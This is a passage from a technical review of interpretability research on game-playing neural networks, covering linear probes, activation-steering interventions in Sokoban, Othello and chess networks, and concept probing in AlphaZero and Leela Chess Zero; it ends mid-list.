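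More simulations produce deeper search trees, with less accurate hidden states at the bottom. The Go and Gomoku agents still played better with more simulations, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

Guei and colleagues explain this by the search averaging values, which lets errors cancel. For example, errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 at four positions in a branch average to zero. They measured the error of values averaged over 1, 15 and 30 successive positions, and in Go the longer averages were much more accurate than single values. Gomoku showed a similar trend, with errors levelling off at about 0.2. Imagining moves after the end of a game also did little harm in Gomoku, because the values stayed accurate for about ten such moves.

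Averaging helps only if the model overrates some positions and underrates others. If it overrates every position in a branch by 0.2, the average is also 0.2 too high. The measurements also follow moves from real games, while much of the search covers moves that neither player made. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model becomes less accurate for policies that differ more from the one that generated its training games. The effect is limited because MuZero's policy keeps the search close to familiar moves.

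Researchers could directly measure how much the model's errors weaken the agent's play. In Go and Gomoku they know the rules, so they could generate the true position after each imagined move, encode it with $R$, and use the result in place of $D$'s output. With the same number of simulations, any gain in playing strength would be the strength lost to the model's errors.

### Predicting where another agent will go

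*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) probed agents for their partners' goals. Three agents move around a plane with three landmarks for 25 time steps. The reward encourages them to cover all the landmarks without colliding, so each agent should go to a different one. Each agent's network receives 14 numbers: its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

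These agents trained together, but each had its own network, so this was not self-play. With standard training, they developed fixed habits. In one run, the third agent went to the third landmark in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its goal without using the activations. For the main probing experiment, the researchers therefore shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, which stopped each agent from relying on a particular partner's habits. They also trained a single network to control all three agents, which is a form of self-play, but they report no probe results for it.

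The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes after training. For each time step, they fitted a linear probe on 75% of the episodes to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end, and tested it on the other 25%.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy for another agent's final landmark |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 50–70% |
| Second hidden layer | Lower than the first |
| The agent's observation | Lower than the first hidden layer |
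| The agent's actions | Close to chance |
| Guessing | 33% |

The paper shows the lower accuracies only as curves. With 1,000 test episodes, each point has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small gaps between curves are unreliable. The introduction claims that linear probes can't decode the goals from the observations, but the results show only that the probes are less accurate there.

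An agent in this experiment can't tell which way its partners are moving, because it doesn't receive their velocities or remember where they were. Anything the probe decodes must come from everyone's current position and the agent's own velocity. That explains why the probe's accuracy is above chance at the first time step, before the partners have done anything, and why it rises as they approach their landmarks.

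Distance is the obvious cue, since an agent close to a landmark will probably end up there. A linear probe can't determine the nearest landmark from raw coordinates because the answer depends on how two locations relate, much as it did for detecting check in the king-and-rook example. A hidden layer can make rough distances available, perhaps even with random weights. But Matiisen and colleagues report no results for an untrained network, or for a simple rule that predicts that each agent will go to its nearest landmark. If that rule were also right 50–70% of the time, the first layer might represent only distances rather than a partner's intentions.

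In a behavioural test, two of the three agents always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free for the trained agent. In the run with fixed habits, the team succeeded in 78% of episodes when the trained agent's favourite landmark was free, but in only 2% or 5% when another was free. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with these partners as with their usual ones. They can therefore respond to where others go, though they could do this by waiting until two landmarks are occupied and going to the third.

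It is unclear how well this kind of probing works in more complicated games. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a personal blog post, describes decoding a partner's hidden goal in a 9×7 gridworld and a failed attempt to do the same in the cooking game Overcooked.

### Beliefs about hidden cards

In card games, an agent needs to know things it cannot see. The best recent study of self-play agents is *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026). In Yōkai, players cooperate to group face-down cards by colour. The main version has two players and nine cards in three colours. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then reveals or places a hint about a card's colour. The players score more if they end the game early, but only if all the groups are correct. Each agent sees which cards its partner looks at but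 not their colours, so the partner's moves are useful evidence. If the partner looks at two cards and puts them together, they are probably the same colour.

The networks have a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. For each trained agent, the researchers fitted linear probes to predict the colour of the card at each board position from this layer's activations. They fitted the probes on 80% of the self-play games and tested them on the rest. They then applied the same probes to games in which the agent played with a partner from a different training run.

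The probes predict colours better than chance in self-play for every training method, but they are less accurate when agents play with unfamiliar partners. Game scores show a similar drop, though the paper reports probe accuracy only in a graph. Agents with standard training averaged 7.5 points with their usual partners and 1.6 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Other-Play, which randomly rotates and recolours the boards during training, averaged 6.6 and 4.8.

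In all the settings where agents learnt to play well, the input shows the colours of cards the agent has already looked at, even after those cards move. A probe can therefore get them right without any memory or inference by the network. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that separate results for seen and unseen cards follow the same pattern. But even for unseen cards, one in three is too low a baseline. If there are three cards of each colour and the agent has seen three blue cards and one red one, the other five are two red and three green, so guessing green is right 60% of the time.

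The drop with unfamiliar partners also has two possible causes. The agent may misread a partner with different habits, or the probe may be inaccurate because it was fitted only on activations from self-play. Fitting new probes on games with unfamiliar partners would distinguish between the two.

*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) compared a probe with a card-counting baseline in Indian Rummy, where each player holds 13 cards and tries to form sets and sequences. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of a face-up pile, which the opponent sees, or an unknown card from the deck. The paper uses the term "self-play", but the agent first imitated a search program and then trained against two fixed rule-based opponents.

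Mohan fitted a linear probe to predict the opponent's hand from 256 activations, using 6,000 games split into separate training and test sets. The card-counting baseline gives equal probability to every card that isn't in the agent's hand or the discards. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random card in the opponent's hand above a random card outside it.

| Method | AUC | Share of the opponent's hand in the top 13 guesses |
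|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 24.9% (3.2 cards) |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% (4.8 cards) |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% (6.1 cards) |

Mohan concludes that the activations identify the opponent's cards better than public information alone could, but the card-counting baseline leaves out some public information. The network's input lists every card the opponent has taken from the face-up pile, and any of these that the opponent hasn't discarded must still be in their hand. Card counting treats them like unseen cards.

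This omission could explain the whole gain. The baseline's 37.3% corresponds to about 35 candidate cards. Suppose three of the opponent's 13 cards came from the face-up pile. A method that named those three and guessed the other ten at random from the remaining 32 candidates would get 3 + 10 × 10/32, or about 6.1 cards, right on average, the same as the probe. Mohan doesn't report how many such cards the opponent usually holds. Fitting the same probe to the network's raw input would show how much the network adds.

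**Comparing activations with exact beliefs.** Even a perfect player can't always know a hidden card, so the best standard for a probe is the belief that an ideal observer would hold. *Echo of Bayes* takes this approach with recurrent networks in two environments, and reports that probes can reconstruct belief distributions from their activations. (Others look for beliefs in language models, including *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026).)

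Nine-card Yōkai is small enough for an exact calculation. With three cards of each colour, there are only 1,680 possible arrangements $x$. After each action $a$ by the partner, an ideal observer who knew the partner's policy $\pi$ would update its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(x) \propto b_{\text{old}}(x)\;\pi(a \mid \text{what the partner would have seen if } x \text{ were true})$$

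The observer also rules out any arrangement that contradicts the cards it has seen. A researcher could get these probabilities by running the partner's network once for each remaining arrangement. If the exact belief gave a card's most likely colour a probability of 70%, even a perfect probe should be right about that card only 70% of the time. Repeating the calculation without the partner's actions would give the accuracy available from elimination alone. A probe that beat that accuracy on unseen cards would be good evidence that the agent learns from what its partner does.

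## Interventions: changing the representation and watching the play

Since a high probe score doesn't show that an agent uses a concept, researchers sometimes change the activations while the agent plays and watch its moves. If the moves change in the way the concept predicts, the activations they changed must affect the agent's decisions. The most detailed small-board interventions concern agents that play the puzzle Sokoban and transformers that predict moves in Othello, and none of those networks learnt by self-play. (Researchers have also intervened on Leela Chess Zero, which plays full-size chess.)

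### Moving activations along a probe's direction

A linear probe's list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ is also a direction in the space of possible activations, and the simplest intervention adds a multiple of it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{w}$$

The probe's total then rises by $\alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$. If $\mathbf{w}$ is (3, 4) and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the total rises by 0.2 × 25 = 5. The edit therefore always changes the probe's output, so we learn nothing about the agent from that change alone. The test is which move the network chooses after computing its remaining layers from $\mathbf{h}'$.

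Almost any large change to a network's activations can alter its play, so the researcher needs to predict a particular move in advance and compare the result with equally large edits in random directions. In a space of 32 activations, the cosine between a random direction and $\mathbf{w}$ is typically about 0.18, so a random edit changes the probe's total by less than a fifth as much as an edit along $\mathbf{w}$. If random edits produce the predicted move as often as edits along the probe's direction, the concept probably did not cause the move.

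The size of the edit matters too. A small $\alpha$ may have no effect, while a large one can push the activations far outside the range that occurs in normal play, where the later layers may produce arbitrary moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, limit this risk by making the smallest edit that raises the probe's total to a chosen target $\tau$:

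$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\max\big(0,\ \tau - \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}\big)$$

With the same $\mathbf{w}$, activations of (1, 0.5) give a total of 5. To reach a target of 30, the edit adds 25/25 = 1 times $\mathbf{w}$, giving (4, 4.5). If the total is already above 30, the edit does nothing. But even the smallest edit can produce an abnormal state, because it may change one activation without changing others that normally vary with it.

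### An agent with no opponent

In Sokoban, a single player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, studies an agent that learnt the game by reinforcement. It received a reward for each box placed on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. The agent has no built-in search and is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in model of the game. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of levels it hadn't seen before.

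Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. A layer updates each square's activations mainly from that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each pass through them is called a *tick*. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this design solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, as if they used the time to plan.

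Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of information about individual squares, and they probed for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Each probe predicts one of five classes: up, down, left, right or never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could only assign it after the level had ended.

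Accuracy is a poor measure here because the agent never pushes a box off roughly nine squares in ten. The researchers used the F1 score instead, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the fraction of the probe's predictions for a class that are right and $R$ is the fraction of that class's squares that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five classes. A probe that always predicted "never" would be about 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.19. Averaging the published scores for each class gives these results:

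| Concept | Probe's input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3×3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input helps probes on the raw board much more than probes on activations. The researchers conclude that the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

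The raw-board baseline is weak because a one-square probe on the raw board uses only what is on that square, while the activations there can combine information from the whole board. An untrained network would be a better comparison. The researchers did probe checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps and found that most of the rise in the scores happens early. But the labels come from each checkpoint's own play, so part of the rise could come from the agent's behaviour becoming easier to predict.

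Another experiment tested whether the agent plans as a list of actions, one for each of the next ten steps. Probes with access to a whole layer predicted these actions only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the plan seems to be organized by place rather than by time.

### How the plan forms

To watch a plan develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 ticks, and decoded the two concepts after each tick. The decoded plan predicted the agent's later moves better as the ticks went by. In their examples, several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, which resembles bidirectional search. The agent found another way when the researchers added a wall across a planned route, but it sometimes kept to its old route when they removed a wall to open a shorter one.

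These are selected examples, but a behavioural test supports them. In one set of puzzles, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the near target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10, and three when it was 14. This is the expected pattern if the plan has to extend backwards from the far end, a few squares per tick, before it can affect the first move.

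### Steering the agent down the longer route

For the main intervention, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to each square on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent (or the box) had moved along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers used 200 levels for the agent's path and 200 for a box's path, with each set made up of 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five probes.

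| Route | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained probes | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 0.0 |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box's path | Trained probes | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% ± 13.9 | 30.9% ± 25.8 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained probes do much better on average, but the random results vary widely. The five random success rates have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one must be roughly 70% or higher. This means some random vectors steered the agent down the long path in most levels. Because there are only two routes, anything that disturbs the short one may be enough to send the agent down the long one.

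The researchers also left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction. Success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's, so much of the effect on the agent's path came from discouraging the short route. A stricter control would put a trained vector with the wrong meaning, such as "up", on the short route. The box results at layer 3 are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

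The researchers also tried to improve the agent's play on 200 corridor levels, none of which it could solve without extra time. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, let it solve some of them. The corridor vector worked well at layer 2, where the box vector did no better than random vectors, but the box vector was the more successful of the two at layer 3. The random control is essential here as well, because an edit that merely delayed the agent could help by giving it time to plan.

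### What the individual channels do

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own agent of the same design and tested edits on ordinary difficult levels instead of purpose-built ones. They used the smallest-edit formula and also set the totals for the other classes to zero. Their box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

Editing with this probe changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent often ignored edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so the researchers also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. This happened in 82.5% of cases. For the agent-direction probe, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

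This result comes from a different test than the 90–99% success rates for the agent's path, so the two may not conflict. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route at every step, in levels where another route was available. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the activations for all the other squares still contained the original plan. They note that the agent usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped.

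A second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), looked for the plan without probes. The network has 32 *channels* in each layer, 96 in all, and each channel has one activation per square. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and classified 59 as *path channels*, which record where a box or the agent will move. For example, a high activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

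Researchers tested the channel labels by stopping groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried random groups of 37 path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

They then changed the channels' activations to make the agent take a different action:

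| Edited with | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |
| Next-action channels, before pooling | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Next-action channels, after pooling | 99.7% ± 0.2 |

The researchers conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so an edit made with it changes those channels too. Their figures support this for the agent's movement. For boxes, editing the channels directly beats editing with the probe by less than four points, and the margins of error overlap. The probe figures are also reused from earlier tests on hard levels, while the new edits may have been tested on easier ones. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising,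 since these channels hold the move the network is about to make, and changing them is weak evidence about planning.

The more important advance is that the researchers could see in the network's weights how a plan grows. The layers are convolutional, like those of the small chess agents, and the researchers call their filters *kernels*. The plan grows roughly like this:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets activate path channels on nearby squares.
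2. Other kernels extend the path. If a box will move right from one square, it will next be on the square to the right, so activation in the "box right" channel spreads one square to the right. Similar kernels spread it backward from the target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path. These can spread back along the path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

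The researchers tested this account by editing weights as well as activations. On a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settles on one. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4 so that the network could sustain longer paths. With this change, the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards (including the border wall). Random damage to the weights would be unlikely to have this effect. They examined one training run in detail and found the same kernels in four others.

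The accounts agree that the network stores its plan square by square, extends it from both ends, improves it with more ticks and uses it to choose moves. They differ more on whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues see signs that the agent evaluates alternative plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, partly because they couldn't find such a value with a probe. The 2025 study did find competition between partial routes, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path's activations to a value, though this strength doesn't reflect the penalty for extra steps. A shorter route tends to win because its two ends meet first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

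### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It was trained on lists of Othello moves to predict the next one. Its training data included no boards, and it never played a game. In Othello, the players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line. To predict a legal move, the network therefore has to infer from the earlier moves whose disc is on each square.

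*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used non-linear probes to decode the board from the network's activations. It also edited the activations to change the decoded board, and found that the board representation was causally linked to the network's predictions. A non-linear probe has no single direction $\mathbf{w}$ to add to the activations, so an edit has to follow the probe's gradient, which changes as the activations change.

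Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes are enough if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The reason is similar to the one in the king-and-rook example. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move, and let $t$ be 1 if black is to move. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal, and no weighted sum of the two can separate equal from unequal values. A linear probe for "black" can therefore fail even if the network represents every disc's owner perfectly.

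With the new labels, researchers can change a disc's owner in the network's representation simply by moving the activations away from the "yours" direction for that square and towards "mine". If the network uses its board representation, the edit should make it favour moves that are legal on the altered board, including some that are illegal on the real one. Nanda and colleagues report that such edits accurately control the network's behaviour.

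Labelling the discs *yours* and *mine* also suits the task better, because the rules for a legal move are then the same for both players. Similarly, a chess probe could score low only because of how the researcher labelled the concept.

A smaller version of the network shows why decoding isn't enough. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compares Othello networks of different depths. Even a one-layer network predicts legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes decode the board from its first layer about as well as from the first layer of a four- or eight-layer network. Edits to the board work about as well in the four-layer network as in the eight-layer one, but in the one-layer network they don't change the moves as they should. This is probably because no layers remain after the edit to work out the legal moves from the altered board.

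Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the decoding results to more networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. Given the one-layer result, learning the layout does not imply that the models use it.

### Which vectors make the best edits?

Researchers can also get editing directions from a sparse autoencoder, a model that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In principle, these features isolate concepts better than a probe's direction does, so edits should have fewer side effects. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) tests this on a 12-layer transformer trained to predict moves in 94 million online chess games between people and bots.

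The researchers took one set of editing vectors from linear probes for the piece on each square. They took a second set from sparse autoencoders, one per layer, which turned 768 activations into 12,288 features. Each test removed one piece from the network's internal representation of the board. For example, if the network is about to move the white knight on f3, the edit subtracts the vector for "white knight on f3", and the network should then move another piece. The researchers measured how much of the network's probability went to moves that are legal without the knight.

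| Edit | Board used to judge legality | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 99.7% |
| Linear probe | Without the piece | 88.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Without the piece | 41% |
| Activations from six tokens later | Board at that later point | 62.0% |

The 88% and 41% described as success rates in the study's abstract are average probabilities, not the share of edits that worked. The probe's vector left the network's first choice unchanged only 0.05% of the time, whereas a random vector of the same length left it unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

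The network could get this high score without updating the rest of the board. Suppose it gives f3 a probability of 60%, other legal choices 39.7% and illegal ones 0.3%. Deleting f3 and rescaling the rest would put over 99% on the other legal choices, most of which would still be legal without the knight. A better measure would be the probability of moves that become possible only when the knight is gone, such as a rook move through f3.

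One example from the study is more persuasive. After white moves a pawn to e4 and black moves one to d5, the network gives a 75.8% probability to moving the e4 pawn, which can capture. The researchers edited the squares of two black pawns so that the e4 pawn was blocked and had nothing to capture. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. The researchers hadn't edited e4, so the change must have come from how the network relates the pawns to each other.

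The comparison favours linear probes, but it doesn't show why. Probes on the autoencoders' features were also much worse at predicting the board state, so these autoencoders may have lost information that better ones would keep. The edits were tested on only one chess network.

**Probes and edits work best at different layers.** The chess probes are most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but edits become less successful after layer 7. Bush and colleagues similarly found that, in a nine-layer Sokoban agent, edits to a box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. A late layer may hold a clear copy of information that the network has already used.

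### What a successful edit proves

If an edit produces the predicted move and random edits don't, the edited direction can influence the agent's choice in the way the concept suggests. This rules out the possibility that the information has no effect on play, which seems to be true of the one-layer Othello network. The result doesn't show that the agent normally relies on that direction, since the edit may create a state that never arises in play. Removing the information tests whether the agent needs it, and the Sokoban path channels pass both this test and the editing test.

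The direction could also represent something other than its label. In Sokoban, the vector labelled "the agent will never step here" might instead represent "this square is blocked". The agent would avoid the square in either case. A researcher could test this by adding the vector at a target square, because a box can finish on a target that the agent never enters. If the agent still pushes a box onto the target, "blocked" is the wrong description.

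A failed edit is weak evidence that the agent doesn't use a concept. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or the network may keep the same information elsewhere and restore it.

Whether any of this amounts to understanding the game depends on how we define understanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a definition that doesn't require a system to resemble a person. Under this definition, a system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable "bridge principles" connect that model to the target, and the model supports reliable prediction. Memorised answers and lucky guesses don't count. Understanding also comes in degrees.

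The Sokoban agent meets much of this standard. Its kernels track how a push moves a box, each position in a channel corresponds to the same square on the board, and the plan predicts box moves far ahead. The edits add evidence that the agent acts on this model, but they can't show how reliable the model is on unfamiliar levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's fixed-size output stage so that it could play on larger boards, it solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than 10 squares. On simple zigzag paths, it solved every board up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however much computing time it had. Freeborn expects this kind of unevenness and calls it "fractured understanding", meaning that a network can be dependable within certain limits without a general grasp of the rule.

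## The same probes on full-size chess networks

Hammersborg and Strümke took the method they used on small boards from a study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues, who include the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. They released the study as a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in *PNAS* in 2022. Later researchers probed two other strong chess networks, so we can check which small-board findings also hold on the full board.

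### What McGrath and colleagues probed

The network has 20 layers of 16,384 activations each, and it trained for a million steps. The probing positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human games, with duplicate positions removed. Each numerical concept had 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for choosing the penalty and 30,000 for the final score. The yes-or-no concepts needed equal numbers of positive and negative positions, so a rare concept could have as few as 50,363 training positions.

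Ninety-three of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, which still evaluated positions with a hand-written formula. The formula adds up separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. Each score can be calculated for either player or as the difference between them, and for different phases of the game.

McGrath and colleagues wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. Most describe specific features, such as forks, pins, open files and isolated pawns. A small group records whether a capture happened on a given square on the next move of the human game. These don't fit the paper's definition of a concept as a function of the position. They also depend on what the player decided to do, so even a perfect probe would make mistakes.

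### The usual pattern in the plots

In a what-when-where plot, a concept that is easy to read from the board has a high score everywhere. A concept that the network has to learn starts with a low score at layer 0 (the raw board) and at step 0 (the untrained network), and its score rises with training and depth.

Many concepts follow the second pattern. Their scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, the scores rise quickly over the first layers and level off around layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network computes these concepts in its first half and uses the second half to choose a move, or to compute features that aren't on their list.

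The gradual rise over the first layers is partly due to geometry. Each filter combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, and a layer applies two sets of filters one after the other, so information can travel two squares per layer. An attack along seven squares therefore needs about four layers. In the earliest layers, a probe can detect only captures between nearby pieces.

The agent's play also changed at around 32,000 steps. The policy gave all opening moves similar probabilities until about 25,000 steps, then settled on the standard ones within roughly 30,000 more. Kramnik compared games between checkpoints before seeing any of the other results. He judged that the agent had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games between the two.

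To relate the concepts to the network's value output, McGrath and colleagues fitted the model

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ lists the scores of several concepts in a position. A large weight means that the value output tends to change with that concept. The weight for material became clearly different from zero by 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility took more than 8,000 steps to do so and grew substantially only from 32,000.

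McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that the network has to learn concepts like material and mobility before it can recognise good openings. The timing is consistent with this, but a rapidly improving agent will probably get better at many things at once, whether or not one causes another. The timing also depends on the training settings, such as how often the self-play games switch to a newer network.

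### Stockfish's score for the whole position

The probe for Stockfish's total score, the most complex concept, reaches an $r^2$ above 0.75 from about layer 10 onward, after at least 64,000 training steps. Its typical error is then about half the standard deviation of the scores, because $\sqrt{1-0.75} = 0.5$.

This is a high score for such a complicated formula, but the formula depends heavily on material. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) attributes about 57% of the variation in a later version of the hand-written score to material. The figure could differ for Stockfish 8 and for human games, but counting material might still account for much of the 0.75. The raw-board baseline doesn't rule this out, because the sparsity penalty makes it hard for a probe to add up the pieces. Subtracting the part of the score that material predicts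 and probing for the rest would test this directly.

A more general difficulty is that Stockfish's score and AlphaZero's value output both estimate who is winning, so they should often agree if both are accurate. A probe could predict Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's own estimate even if AlphaZero computed that estimate in a completely different way from Stockfish.

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of the probe's errors, or about 15 positions. In 12 of them the probe's score for white was higher than Stockfish's, and in all 12 white could capture black's queen. They attribute this to a difference in how the programs search. Stockfish's search continues until a series of captures is over, so its formula can ignore captures that are about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, and its network then has to evaluate the unfinished position.

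The largest errors involve queens, as expected, since the queen is the most valuable piece. The probe was fitted to predict a score that still counts the black queen, so its errors suggest that the activations it relies on already reflect the capture.

### Does a mate threat require look-ahead?

McGrath and colleagues define a mate threat as a position in which the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. A person would detect one by imagining the opponent's move and checking that every reply fails. The probe's score rises through the whole network, so the later layers seem to add to the calculation.

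In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself, and not only the search, looks at least one move ahead. The training loss encourages this because the policy has to predict which moves the search will favor, and the search avoids moves that allow checkmate. In the journal version, they write more cautiously that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded".

The caution is justified, because a mate threat is a property of the current board. The network could learn typical patterns, such as a protected queen next to a trapped king, without representing the position after the move. The probe might also rely on a feature that merely correlates with mate threats, such as several enemy pieces near an exposed king.

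Pairs of nearly identical positions could test the second possibility. In one, the opponent threatens mate, and in the other, a single pawn has moved to give the king an escape square. The attacking pieces are the same, so a probe that only detects an exposed king should give both positions similar scores.

### Concepts that fade and concepts that never appear

In well-trained networks, some concepts are easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. These include Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops). McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the information in further calculations and then discards it, or converts it to a non-linear form.

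The sparsity penalty could produce the same result. If a later layer spreads a concept over more activations, or represents it with smaller ones, a sparse probe will score lower even though the concept is still linearly decodable. Refitting the probes with a penalty that doesn't favour zero weights would help test this.

Independent evidence supports the idea that the network discards imbalance. At the end of training, imbalance has a weight close to zero in the model of the value output, so the network doesn't seem to use it in its final evaluation.

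How easily a probe can read material from the network depends on how material is defined. Stockfish's material score varies with the phase of the game and includes adjustments for the position. It becomes harder to read in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The difference in material based on conventional piece values becomes easier to read in deeper layers. Someone who tested only Stockfish's score might wrongly conclude that the later layers contain little information about material.

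A few concepts score near zero in every layer and at every checkpoint, and others never get beyond a low score. Many of the low-scoring concepts involve pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their only bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty is partly responsible, because there are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece and the probe needs weights for many squares.

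But this concept is also non-linear. The bishop's colour determines which pawns count, so no weighted sum of the board can compute it in every position. A researcher could separate the two explanations by using only positions in which the player's only bishop is on a light square. The concept is then the number of pawns on light squares, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the probe still failed on the raw board, the penalty would be the cause.

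### The second training run

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on an agent trained from a different random seed and describe the development of concepts as remarkably consistent between the two runs. As with the first run, they present their evidence as plots, and they give no numerical measure of how closely the runs agree.

Their comparison of openings shows that agents with similar concepts can play differently. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Of four fully trained agents, two gave one reply a probability of about 90% and the other two gave the alternative more than 85%, a difference that concepts shared by all four can't explain.

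### The replication on Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero isn't public, so outside researchers can't check the results directly. Hammersborg and Strümke repeated part of the study on Leela Chess Zero in a 2023 preprint, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Volunteers' computers generate Leela's self-play games, and a central server trains the network. The project has published networks with AlphaZero's design, including checkpoints from training.

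Hammersborg and Strümke chose 12 checkpoints, with more of them from early in training. They probed for eight concepts:

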